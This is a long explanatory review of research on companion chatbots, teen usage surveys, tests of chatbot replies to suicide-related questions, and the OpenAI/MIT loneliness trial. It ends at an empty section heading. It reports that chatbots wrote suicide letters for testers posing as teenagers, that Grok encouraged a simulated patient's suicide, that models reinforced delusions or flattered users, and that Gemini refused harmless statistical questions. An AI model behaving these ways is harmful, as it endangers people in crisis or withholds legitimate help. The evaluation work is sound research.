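# Companion chatbots, suicide risk and emotional dependence: what the studies show

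## What companion chatbots are, and how many teenagers use them

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. On Replika and Character.AI, two well-known examples, users pick or design a character and talk with it for as long as they like. Some people also confide in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have many other uses, from homework help to programming. Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative died, and people disagree about whether these chatbots make the people who confide in them lonelier, more dependent or more likely to harm themselves.

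Whether someone counts as a companion user depends on how they use a chatbot as much as on which one they use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University in the United States, calls adults "AI companion users" if they turn to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for social, emotional and personal purposes. By that definition, 27% of American adults who use the internet are companion users, whether or not they have ever used a dedicated companion app such as Replika.

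The possible harms differ too. Suicidal ideation means thinking about or planning suicide. Far more people have suicidal thoughts than attempt suicide, and far more attempt suicide than die by it, so studies of suicidal thoughts alone can't establish an effect on deaths. Emotional dependence means feeling that you need the chatbot and being distressed when you are apart from it. Problematic use is excessive or compulsive use that has bad consequences for the user. Researchers measure both with questionnaires.

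Four kinds of study bear on the dispute. In a survey, researchers question a sample of people once to learn how common a habit is. In a response test, they send prepared messages to a chatbot and grade its replies, either one at a time or, in a multi-turn test, over a whole conversation. This shows what the chatbot will write to someone in distress, but not what that person would do next, because no real users take part. In a panel study, researchers question the same people several times to see which change came first. In a randomised trial, they assign people to conditions by chance, such as a month with or without a chatbot, so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the conditions.

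Surveys are cheap and plentiful, but they can mislead about causes in two ways. Suppose depression keeps a teenager up at night talking to a chatbot and also leads to suicidal thoughts. A pollster who sees only the chatbot use and the suicidal thoughts may conclude that one caused the other, an error known as confounding. Now suppose a boy with no friends at his new school starts talking to a chatbot because he is lonely. The pollster may conclude that the chatbot made him lonely, which is reverse causation. A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can help in the boy's case by showing that he was lonely before he used the chatbot. It helps less with the depressed teenager, because the depression may have come before both the chatbot use and the suicidal thoughts. Random assignment addresses both problems by putting roughly equal numbers of depressed and lonely people in each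 group, but few trials are large or long enough to measure effects on an outcome as rare as suicide.

### The 2025 Common Sense Media survey

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and much of the public argument starts from this figure. Robb and Mann wrote the report for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's media use and campaigns on it.

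This poll was conducted more carefully than most on the subject. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from NORC's standing panel, which it recruits by selecting US households at random, so each household's chance of selection is known. The other 341 came from Prodege, a commercial panel whose members join through emails, phone alerts and banners, so their chance of selection cannot be calculated. NORC weighted the whole sample to match American teenagers on age, sex, region, race or ethnicity and parents' education, and used a statistical model to reduce any bias the volunteers might introduce. The margin of error is plus or minus 4.2 percentage points. The response rate for the randomly recruited panel was 10.3%, after accounting for losses at every stage of recruitment.

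Among all teenagers, 72% had used a companion at least once, 52% were regular users, and 13% used one daily. Robb and Mann count anyone who uses a companion at least a few times a month as a regular user.

Of all teenagers surveyed, 31% rated conversations with AI companions as at least equal to conversations with real-life friends, with 21% calling them about as satisfying and 10% more satisfying. Two-thirds found them less satisfying. NORC put the question to everybody, including the 28% who had never used a companion, and only 2% gave no answer, so most of the non-users rated conversations they had never had. *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025), an article in the trade newspaper Education Week, incorrectly reported that about one in three companion users found time with the technology more satisfying than time with friends. The correct figure is 10%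 of all teenagers surveyed.

Of the 758 teenagers who had used an AI companion, 33% had at some point taken a serious or important matter to one instead of a person, and half of those had done so only once or twice. The 33% equals roughly 24% of all teenagers. Of these users, 6% spent more time with AI companions than with friends, or about 4% of all teenagers, while 80% spent more time with friends.

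The survey's weak point is its definition of a companion. Before answering, the teenagers read that AI companions are like "digital friends or characters", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions did not. However, the listed uses of a companion included chatting about one's interests or "anything on your mind", so a 14-year-old who had once asked ChatGPT about a favourite band could truthfully have said they had used one.

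Robb and Mann warn that some respondents may have confused general AI use with companion use, which would have inflated the totals. Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, told Klein that the high percentage made him wonder whether some teenagers had done this, but he said "it's likely still a lot of kids using" companions.

When NORC asked in the same survey how teenagers used or saw AI companions, 46% of all teenagers picked "as a tool or program". A smaller share, 33%, picked at least one social use, such as practising conversation (18%), emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%), and romance or flirting (8%). So more than half of the teenagers counted in the 72% reported no social use. Users' most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%), and fewer than one in ten said that a companion helped them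 feel less lonely. The 33% is probably a better estimate of how many American teenagers use chatbots as companions in the ordinary sense, and it is still a large number.

Common Sense Media also has a position to defend. Before the survey, it had already recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions, based on its own tests of chatbot replies. Its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), announced that it was backing legislation to ban the products for minors, and quoted its chief executive, James Steyer, describing "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". Steyer's description is hard to reconcile with the finding that 80% of users spend more time with friends than with AI companions, or with Robb and Mann's own judgement that most teenagers approach the tools pragmatically. This doesn't discredit the data, which an outside organisation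 collected. The published report also gives the wording of each question and who was asked it, so readers can spot the overstatement.

### How the figure moves with the question

Later surveys covered related habits but worded their questions differently. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal JAMA Pediatrics, reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Most of the team work at RAND, an American research organisation. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed young people in 16 countries, and Gault (2026) reported the AI results for the news site 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI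 Companions*. The Rithm Project surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 about their relationships with AI, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, ages 13–17, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | The same teenagers | Uses one for social practice, support, role-play, friendship or romance | 33% |
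| Gallup, reported by Gault | 16 countries, ages 15–22, summer 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, ages 12–21, November 2025 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| Rithm Project, reported by KEYT | US, ages 13–24, report of March 2026 | In a relationship with a "personified AI" character | 15% |
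| Common Sense Media | US, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Would turn to a chatbot first about feelings | 5% |

The two rows from the 2026 census describe the same children. SSRS found that 86% of them use AI, and that 37% of those users, or about a third of all the children, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Many did so rarely, with 14% of users doing it less than once a month and 5% daily. Older users were more likely to have done it, at 48% of those aged 16 and 17 compared with 29% of those aged 9 to 12. When SSRS asked all the children whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. A campaigner or a company could therefore give parents different impressions, both based on accurate figures, by citing only the third who have confided in AI or only the 5% who would turn to it first.

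McBain and colleagues asked about seeking help from any type of chatbot. According to RAND's press release for the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the question covered advice or help from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI and Meta AI when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed". The 19.2% who had sought it correspond to about 8.2 million young Americans, and almost match the 19.8% who had received counselling from a mental health professional. A similar RAND survey a year earlier found 13.1%, close to the 12% of teenagers who told NORC in spring 2025 that they used companions for emotional or mental health support. The age ranges differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that answers are more consistent when surveys ask about a purpose than when they rely on the word "companion".

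Of those who had sought such help, 42.8% did so at least monthly, or around 8% of everyone in the sample. Nearly two-thirds (63.3%) had told nobody. Some 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND treats that figure with suspicion because chatbots tend to flatter their users, and people may be rating the flattery rather than the advice.

Gallup's 33% has little in common with the 33% from Robb and Mann beyond its size, so it does not confirm their result. Gallup surveyed 15,925 people between 28 May and 21 August 2026, with support from the Pinterest Impact Fund, and used online samples without random selection in 14 of the 16 countries, according to a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). Gault reports that interest in AI was lowest in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom,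 where nearly half of young people had used it at most a few times in the past month. The share of young Americans who use AI for companionship could therefore be well under a third. Among those who had AI companions, almost half of Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Surveys elsewhere in Europe show a similar spread. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reported that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds in the United Kingdom had ever interacted with an AI companion and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support, a ratio close to that between the first two rows of the table. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of the 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 whom Ipsos BVA surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026 had discussed intimate or personal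 matters with a chatbot. "Personal matters" includes much besides mental health support.

### From counting users to counting harm

Robb and Mann argue that because nearly three-quarters of teenagers have used companions, harm to even a small percentage would put significant numbers of young people at risk. Their reasoning is sound, but they didn't measure how much more harm users suffered than the same teenagers would have suffered without a chatbot. The closest figure in their survey is the 34% of users who had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, most of them once or twice. That discomfort could have come from a dangerous product or from something as minor as an awkward joke.

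In the 2026 census, 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Average happiness, on a scale from zero to ten, was 7.9 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never use AI. But "AI" here includes search-engine summaries and homework tools, so a daily user may never have confided in a chatbot. Teenagers are also more likely to use AI every day (29%) than 9- to 12-year-olds (17%). If loneliness increases with age, this age difference would explain part of the loneliness gap.

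Other results fit the idea that unhappy children seek out someone or something to talk to. Among AI users, 45% of those who feel lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. In the RAND survey, young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice (odds ratio 1.89, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). People who confide in chatbots were therefore probably worse off, on average, to begin with, so a simple comparison with everyone else will make chatbots look harmful even if they have no effect or help a little. These results don't rule out that chatbots also do harm, since a lonely child can start using one for comfort and end up lonelier.

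Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but its researchers, quoted by Gault, say they cannot tell which came first or whether other circumstances explain both. Common Sense Media gives the same warning about its census. It plans to repeat the census in later years with a new group of children each time. This will show whether loneliness and AI use rise together across the country, but not whether an individual child became lonely before or after starting to use AI heavily.

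## How chatbots answer questions about suicide: the RAND study and later tests

*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, published in *Psychiatric Services* on 26 August 2025, is the best-known test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Ryan McBain, the RAND researcher who led the survey of young people seeking mental health advice from chatbots, also led this study. On the day it was published, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. An Associated Press story, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), covered both the study and the lawsuit. McBain's team had tested models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced, though the timing made the study look like an assessment of the chatbots of that summer.

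### The 2024 test

The team began with 30 questions that a person might ask a chatbot. Some were about statistics or policy, some were about how people attempt suicide, and some were requests for advice or help. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists then used a five-point scale to rate the risk that someone could use a direct answer to each question to harm themselves. The average rating placed each question at one of five levels, from very low risk (for example, which US state has the highest suicide rate) to very high risk (requests for instructions).

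In October 2024 the team sent every question 100 times each to GPT-4o mini ("ChatGPT" in the paper), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They repeated the questions because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Two researchers coded all 9,000 replies. A reply counted as direct if it gave specific information that answered the question, and as not direct if the chatbot refused, changed the subject or kept to generalities. When a reply was not direct, the coders also noted whether it urged the user to seek help or gave a hotline number.

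The table gives the share of replies that were direct.

| Risk level of the question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 1,800 replies to the six questions in the bottom row was a direct answer. McBain told O'Brien and Ortutay that he was "relatively pleasantly surprised" by this. The problems were in the middle of the scale. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT answered 73% of low-risk questions directly, slightly below its rate for questions the clinicians rated high-risk. The team was most worried that ChatGPT and Claude often gave direct answers about how lethal different methods are.

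Across the three chatbots, the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk questions. This evidence is weaker than 9,000 replies might suggest, because only 24 of the 30 questions covered these four risk levels, and the other six were at the highest level. Asking a question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, but not how the chatbot would answer a different question of equal risk.

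The team also compared the chatbots by their odds of answering directly, which are the chance that a chatbot answers directly divided by the chance that it doesn't. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of eleven studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report that Claude's odds were 2.01 times ChatGPT's (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.37) and Gemini's were 0.09 times ChatGPT's (0.08 to 0.11). At those ratios, if ChatGPT answered a question directly half the time, Claude would do so about 67% of the time and Gemini about 8%.

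The table shows that Claude and ChatGPT behaved identically at both ends of the risk scale, and that Claude gave fewer direct answers to high-risk questions. Claude's overall lead in direct answers must therefore come from the low- and medium-risk questions, where a direct answer is more likely to help. So the 2.01 does not mean that Claude was twice as dangerous.

### Direct answers and harmful ones

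The clinicians rated the questions without seeing the replies, and the team did not grade the replies for quality. The team coded a reply that gave a statistic as direct, whether or not the chatbot then asked if the user was safe. One medium-risk question came from a person who was having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025), McBain said a good reply to it would acknowledge that this sounds really difficult, suggest a mental health expert and give the hotline number. The coders could well have marked that reply as not direct, the same code they gave a flat refusal, though they would have recorded the hotline number separately.

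Refusals also have drawbacks. Gemini did not directly answer three-quarters of the very-low-risk questions, including requests for basic statistics, and McBain thought Google might have "gone overboard". ChatGPT often gave no direct answer when asked for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, a question the clinicians considered low risk. Petrova reports that when it did refer people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current US crisis line. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician on the team, summed up the usual reply to suicidal thoughts as "You should call the suicide hotline. Seeya." A single word such as "firearm" may also have triggered some refusals, regardless of what the user meant.

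A chatbot can also withdraw from a user without refusing outright. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 practising therapists and trainees helped assess multi-turn conversations with one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The model pulled back as users disclosed more risk, according to Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*. A count of dangerous answers would miss this, because withdrawing from a suicidal user would not be counted as a dangerous answer.

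The risk levels came from a convenience sample of thirteen clinicians, and another panel might have sorted the questions differently. Still, other tests of models from that period also found that they had trouble judging risk. Elbarbary and colleagues describe one in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini assessed cases of suicidal veterans. The models rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did and the least acute cases higher, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran.

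The models were better at judging other people's replies. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, an earlier study by McBain's team, tested how three models graded 48 possible replies to suicidal people. Their grades correlated strongly with expert suicidologists' grades (0.81 to 0.96). But each model rated at least three-quarters of the replies more highly than the experts did, and a chatbot that overrates poor replies may also be more likely to write them.

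The RAND study's most important limitation for companion chatbots is that McBain's team sent each question alone, in standard wording, through the platforms that software developers use. The team tested no companion products and involved no real users. A person in distress may talk for hours, in slang, to a character they have known for months. McBain told the Harvard Gazette that a request for advice followed by a series of questions about means should set off a different kind of alarm from any one of those questions alone, but his study could not test whether chatbots respond that way.

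### Longer conversations

On the day the study appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". Earlier that month, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT a long series of questions. With little prompting, it wrote suicide letters addressed to parents, siblings and friends. The RAND questions included no such task, so a chatbot that refused to answer all six of the most dangerous questions could still write a suicide letter.

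Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) compared chatbots' responses to single messages with their responses in longer conversations. Its researchers worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and tested ChatGPT (GPT-5), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using teen accounts where available. The chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide much better than before and often replied well to a single clear message. When symptoms emerged gradually over many messages, the chatbots missed warning signs, focused on side details and kept giving general advice when they should have directed the teenager to an adult. Meta objected that the test did not cover its later updates, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

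The assessment is persuasive about how chatbots fail, but less persuasive about how many teenagers these failures affect. It describes mental health support as one of the most common ways teenagers use AI, but bases this on the 2025 survey's count of everyone who had ever tried a companion chatbot, most of whom did not use one for emotional support.

Mpathic, a Seattle company, reached a similar result in May 2026 with a more standardised test. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic ran them on six models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. Almost all the models did worse when the signs of risk were subtle. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to improve how their models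 handle these conversations, so it has an interest both in pleasing its clients and in finding problems with their models.

*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, gives the best measure of how conversation length affects performance. Across 25 models, the average score was 74.2% on single-turn tasks and 68.5% on multi-turn ones. That gap is much smaller than Common Sense Media suggested when it said performance "degraded dramatically", but the two tests used different conversations and scoring, and very long chats may go worse than either test shows. *DistressBench* does not explain the gap, because its clinicians did not agree reliably enough when labelling individual turns.

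Its main finding is that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, the model then left out at least one step that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) misreports this as a failure by 35% of chatbots. The figure is a share of conversations, and it includes those where the model omitted only one step.

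These tests also use different criteria for a good reply, so the same closing line can raise a chatbot's score on one and lower it on another. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes a 2025 test of six models that gave credit for inviting the user to continue the conversation. Common Sense Media treats such invitations as a design fault that keeps teenagers talking to a machine when they should be talking to a person. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may take an abrupt ending as rejection, but talking to a chatbot all night may keep them from going to a parent for help.

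### What had changed by 2026

Scores from different tests can't show whether chatbots have improved, because the questions and grading change along with the models. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, therefore ran old and new models through the same conversations. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It wrote profiles for 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

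The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 did. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

In most of the remaining problem cases, a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models would still write stories about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes to loved ones. They often expressed concern as they did so. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* describes replies that urge the user to find support and supply the distressing material in the same message. This is an improvement over older models, which more often supplied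 the material without any caution, but a grader who checks only for a hotline number will pass some bad replies.

Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so its percentages are not rates among real users. It could test the older models only through developer platforms, and the apps people used at the time may have had extra safeguards. It tested current models both ways and found the apps generally no safer, apart from their banners pointing to sources of help. This suggests that the RAND team's use of developer platforms is a smaller flaw than it first appears. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulations more lifelike. Transluce has published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies so that others can check the work.

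Progress has been uneven across companies. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models on a simulated patient with psychosis. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, encouraged the patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*.

### Companion apps, and the person behind the message

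Most of these tests used general-purpose assistants. The few that looked at more specialised products had less reassuring results. An October 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, covered in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, found that companion chatbots handled simulated teenagers in crisis worse than general-purpose assistants did. Another team sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of which were meant for mental health, as Nichols reported for Scienceline. Elbarbary and colleagues note that none of the 29 met the criteria for an adequate response. The large assistants' improvement since 2024 is well documented, but no published test of companion apps is nearly as large as Transluce's, so it is largely unknown whether the products that people use mainly for friendship or romance have improved too.

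When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, sent the chatbot more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports a very different response from Sonar and Alongside, two services that schools provide to their pupils. When testers simulated a crisis, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school.

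No child was in danger in these conversations. Researchers simulate them because they can't ethically expose someone in crisis to a chatbot that may fail them. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its 2025 assessment did not examine whether teenagers follow advice to seek professional help, or whether the hotlines work for those who call. A person may tell nobody even after a perfect reply, so these tests don't show how the quality of a reply affects whether someone seeks help.

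## Emotional use of ChatGPT and loneliness: the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of real ChatGPT users rather than simulated conversations. One analysed how people were already using the product, and the other was a four-week randomised trial. Neither study can show that heavy use makes people lonely, though both are often cited as evidence that it does. In October 2025 the trial's team replaced its main findings.

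### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, they ran about 36 million automated checks instead of reading the chats, and kept only the resulting labels.

Each check, or classifier, is a written instruction to a language model. It describes one emotional cue, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey" or "sweetie", and asks the model to answer yes, no or unsure on whether the cue is present. The 25 classifiers are split into two tiers, and the first has five broad ones, for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If one of these is positive, the program runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, which cover things like seeking support or expressing affection. If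 none is, it skips them and records a "no". This saves a great deal of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content, but a conversation that the broad classifiers miss never reaches the narrower ones. The team tested each classifier on only a small set of internal examples, and it treats the results as a description of broad patterns.

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which the user speaks and ChatGPT answers aloud in real time. In an earlier batch of 398,707 conversations, most of the cues were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. The team selected people who ranked among the top 1,000 users of the mode on any given day. About 6,000 of these heavy users held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and the team tracked them for up to three months.

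Even among these unusually heavy voice users, most people set off most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Because the group used voice so heavily, this doesn't mean that one in ten ChatGPT users has an emotional relationship with it. Phang and colleagues ranked the users separately for each classifier, so the people whose chatbot most often used pet names may not be the people who most often sought support.

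The survey found smaller differences. A pop-up on the ChatGPT website drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used the voice mode. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used ChatGPT only by talking to it on a phone would not have seen the pop-up. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The team had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare for around 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed more affection and sought more support in their chats, which suggests that the classifiers detect real differences in how users relate to ChatGPT.

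To see whether people became more attached over time, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations containing a given cue. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. A rising line could mean that ChatGPT was making someone more attached, or that something had happened in their life, such as a marriage ending. The researchers write that they "lack sufficient information about users" to separate these explanations, and that a purely observational study cannot directly connect the model's behaviour to how people use it.

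### A month of assigned conversations

In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot. They recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service for finding paid participants, and 981 finished. Participants used GPT-4o through a new ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who completed the study received $100.

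The nine conditions combined three modes with three kinds of topic. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice that the team had instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or talked to an engaging voice with a livelier personality than ChatGPT's default. Within each mode, a third of the participants received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, a third received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and a third could talk about anything.

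Four questionnaires supplied the outcomes:

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight-question version | 1–4 | Start of study |
| Socialising with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, six questions | 0–5 | Start of study |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, nine questions | 1–5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | End of week 1 |

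A person's score is the average of their answers. Higher scores are worse on every scale except socialising, which covers contact with family and friends and whether the person could turn to them for help. The last column matters for dependence and problematic use because if a talkative voice made people more dependent within days and the effect then held steady, the first measurement would already include the increase and later scores would show no further change.

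Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Their mean age was 39.9, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Most were therefore much more like adults completing a paid daily task than teenagers who talk to a favourite character for hours at night.

### What changed between March and October 2025

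In the March version, Fang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, users of either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. The advantage shrank with longer use, especially for the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and problematic use. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* described the voice result as cause and effect, writing that voice use "decreased loneliness and dependence" at low to moderate levels.

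In the October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) no longer report benefits from voice. They detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their assigned condition. The revision covers the same 981 people and 300,000 or more messages, so the difference comes from the analysis.

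The October result is the one to cite. Before the trial began, the team publicly registered the questions of whether the mode and the type of conversation would each affect the four outcomes. The October analysis found no detectable effect of either. Some summaries still include the older findings. In July 2026, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the joint summary of the two studies, still stated that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage". The platform paper, which summarises the trial as it stood in March, also includes the earlier finding of a benefit from voice.

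Some of the March results could have arisen by chance. The team compared two voices with text, and two sets of prompts with open conversation, on four outcomes, for a total of 16 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of those would look significant even if none of the conditions had any effect. The team also tested whether the effects varied with time spent and with people's starting scores, which created more chances of a false positive.

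The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that the effect is zero. About 327 people finished in each mode. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Adjusting for starting scores raises that chance. A large difference between typing and talking is therefore unlikely at about five minutes of use a day. However, the trial could easily have missed an effect limited to a few vulnerable people, and it provides little evidence about the effects of two hours of use a day.

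In the March results, how lonely participants were before the month-long trial largely determined how lonely they were after it. In a model predicting loneliness at the end, the coefficient for loneliness at the start was 0.877. Both scores used the same four-point questionnaire scale, so the model predicts that two otherwise similar participants who began one point apart would finish about 0.88 points apart.

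### Why time spent is hard to interpret

The team randomly assigned participants to type or talk, so it could attribute a later difference between those groups to the mode. But participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot. Someone who talked for 20 minutes when five would have been enough may have done so because of a bad week, a lack of friends or trouble sleeping, any of which could also make the person lonelier.

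Phang and colleagues report that, among the 981 participants, the heaviest users had significant falls in socialising and significant rises in dependence and problematic use. The team adjusted for starting scores, which makes this more informative than a single survey that only compares lonely people with everyone else. But a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and starting scores can't account for later events, such as a break-up in week two. People who were lonelier at the start also showed more emotional cues in their chats, so their state of mind was already shaping how they used the chatbot. Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's lead author, told AI Frontiers that the open question was whether loneliness was increasing use or the reverse. The MIT Media Lab summary likewise describes the links with heavy use as correlations and "not causal".

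Usage time also complicates the March comparison of voice with text. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while people with the engaging voice averaged 6.16, about 40% more. The mode seems to have changed how long people used the chatbot, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can reintroduce the bias that random assignment removes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each group is lonely and that neither mode affects loneliness. In the text group, lonely people use the chatbot for five minutes a day and the others for three. The engaging voice is more fun, so everyone who gets it stays two minutes longer, which makes seven minutes for the lonely and five for the others. The averages are then four minutes for text and six for voice, close to the real ones. Among people who use the chatbot for five minutes a day, everyone in the text group is lonely and no one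 in the voice group is. Comparing people with equal usage therefore makes the voice appear to prevent loneliness, even though it has no effect in this example.

Adjusting for time can also mislead in the other direction. If long sessions make people lonelier, a voice that keeps them talking harms them by prolonging their sessions, and comparing people with equal time hides that harm. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Comparing whole groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, avoids both errors. The first error may have produced the March benefit, which would explain why an advantage that appeared at equal time did not remain as an effect of the assigned conditions. This is an inference from the design and the average times, and does not come from Fang and colleagues.

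### Who and what the trial left out

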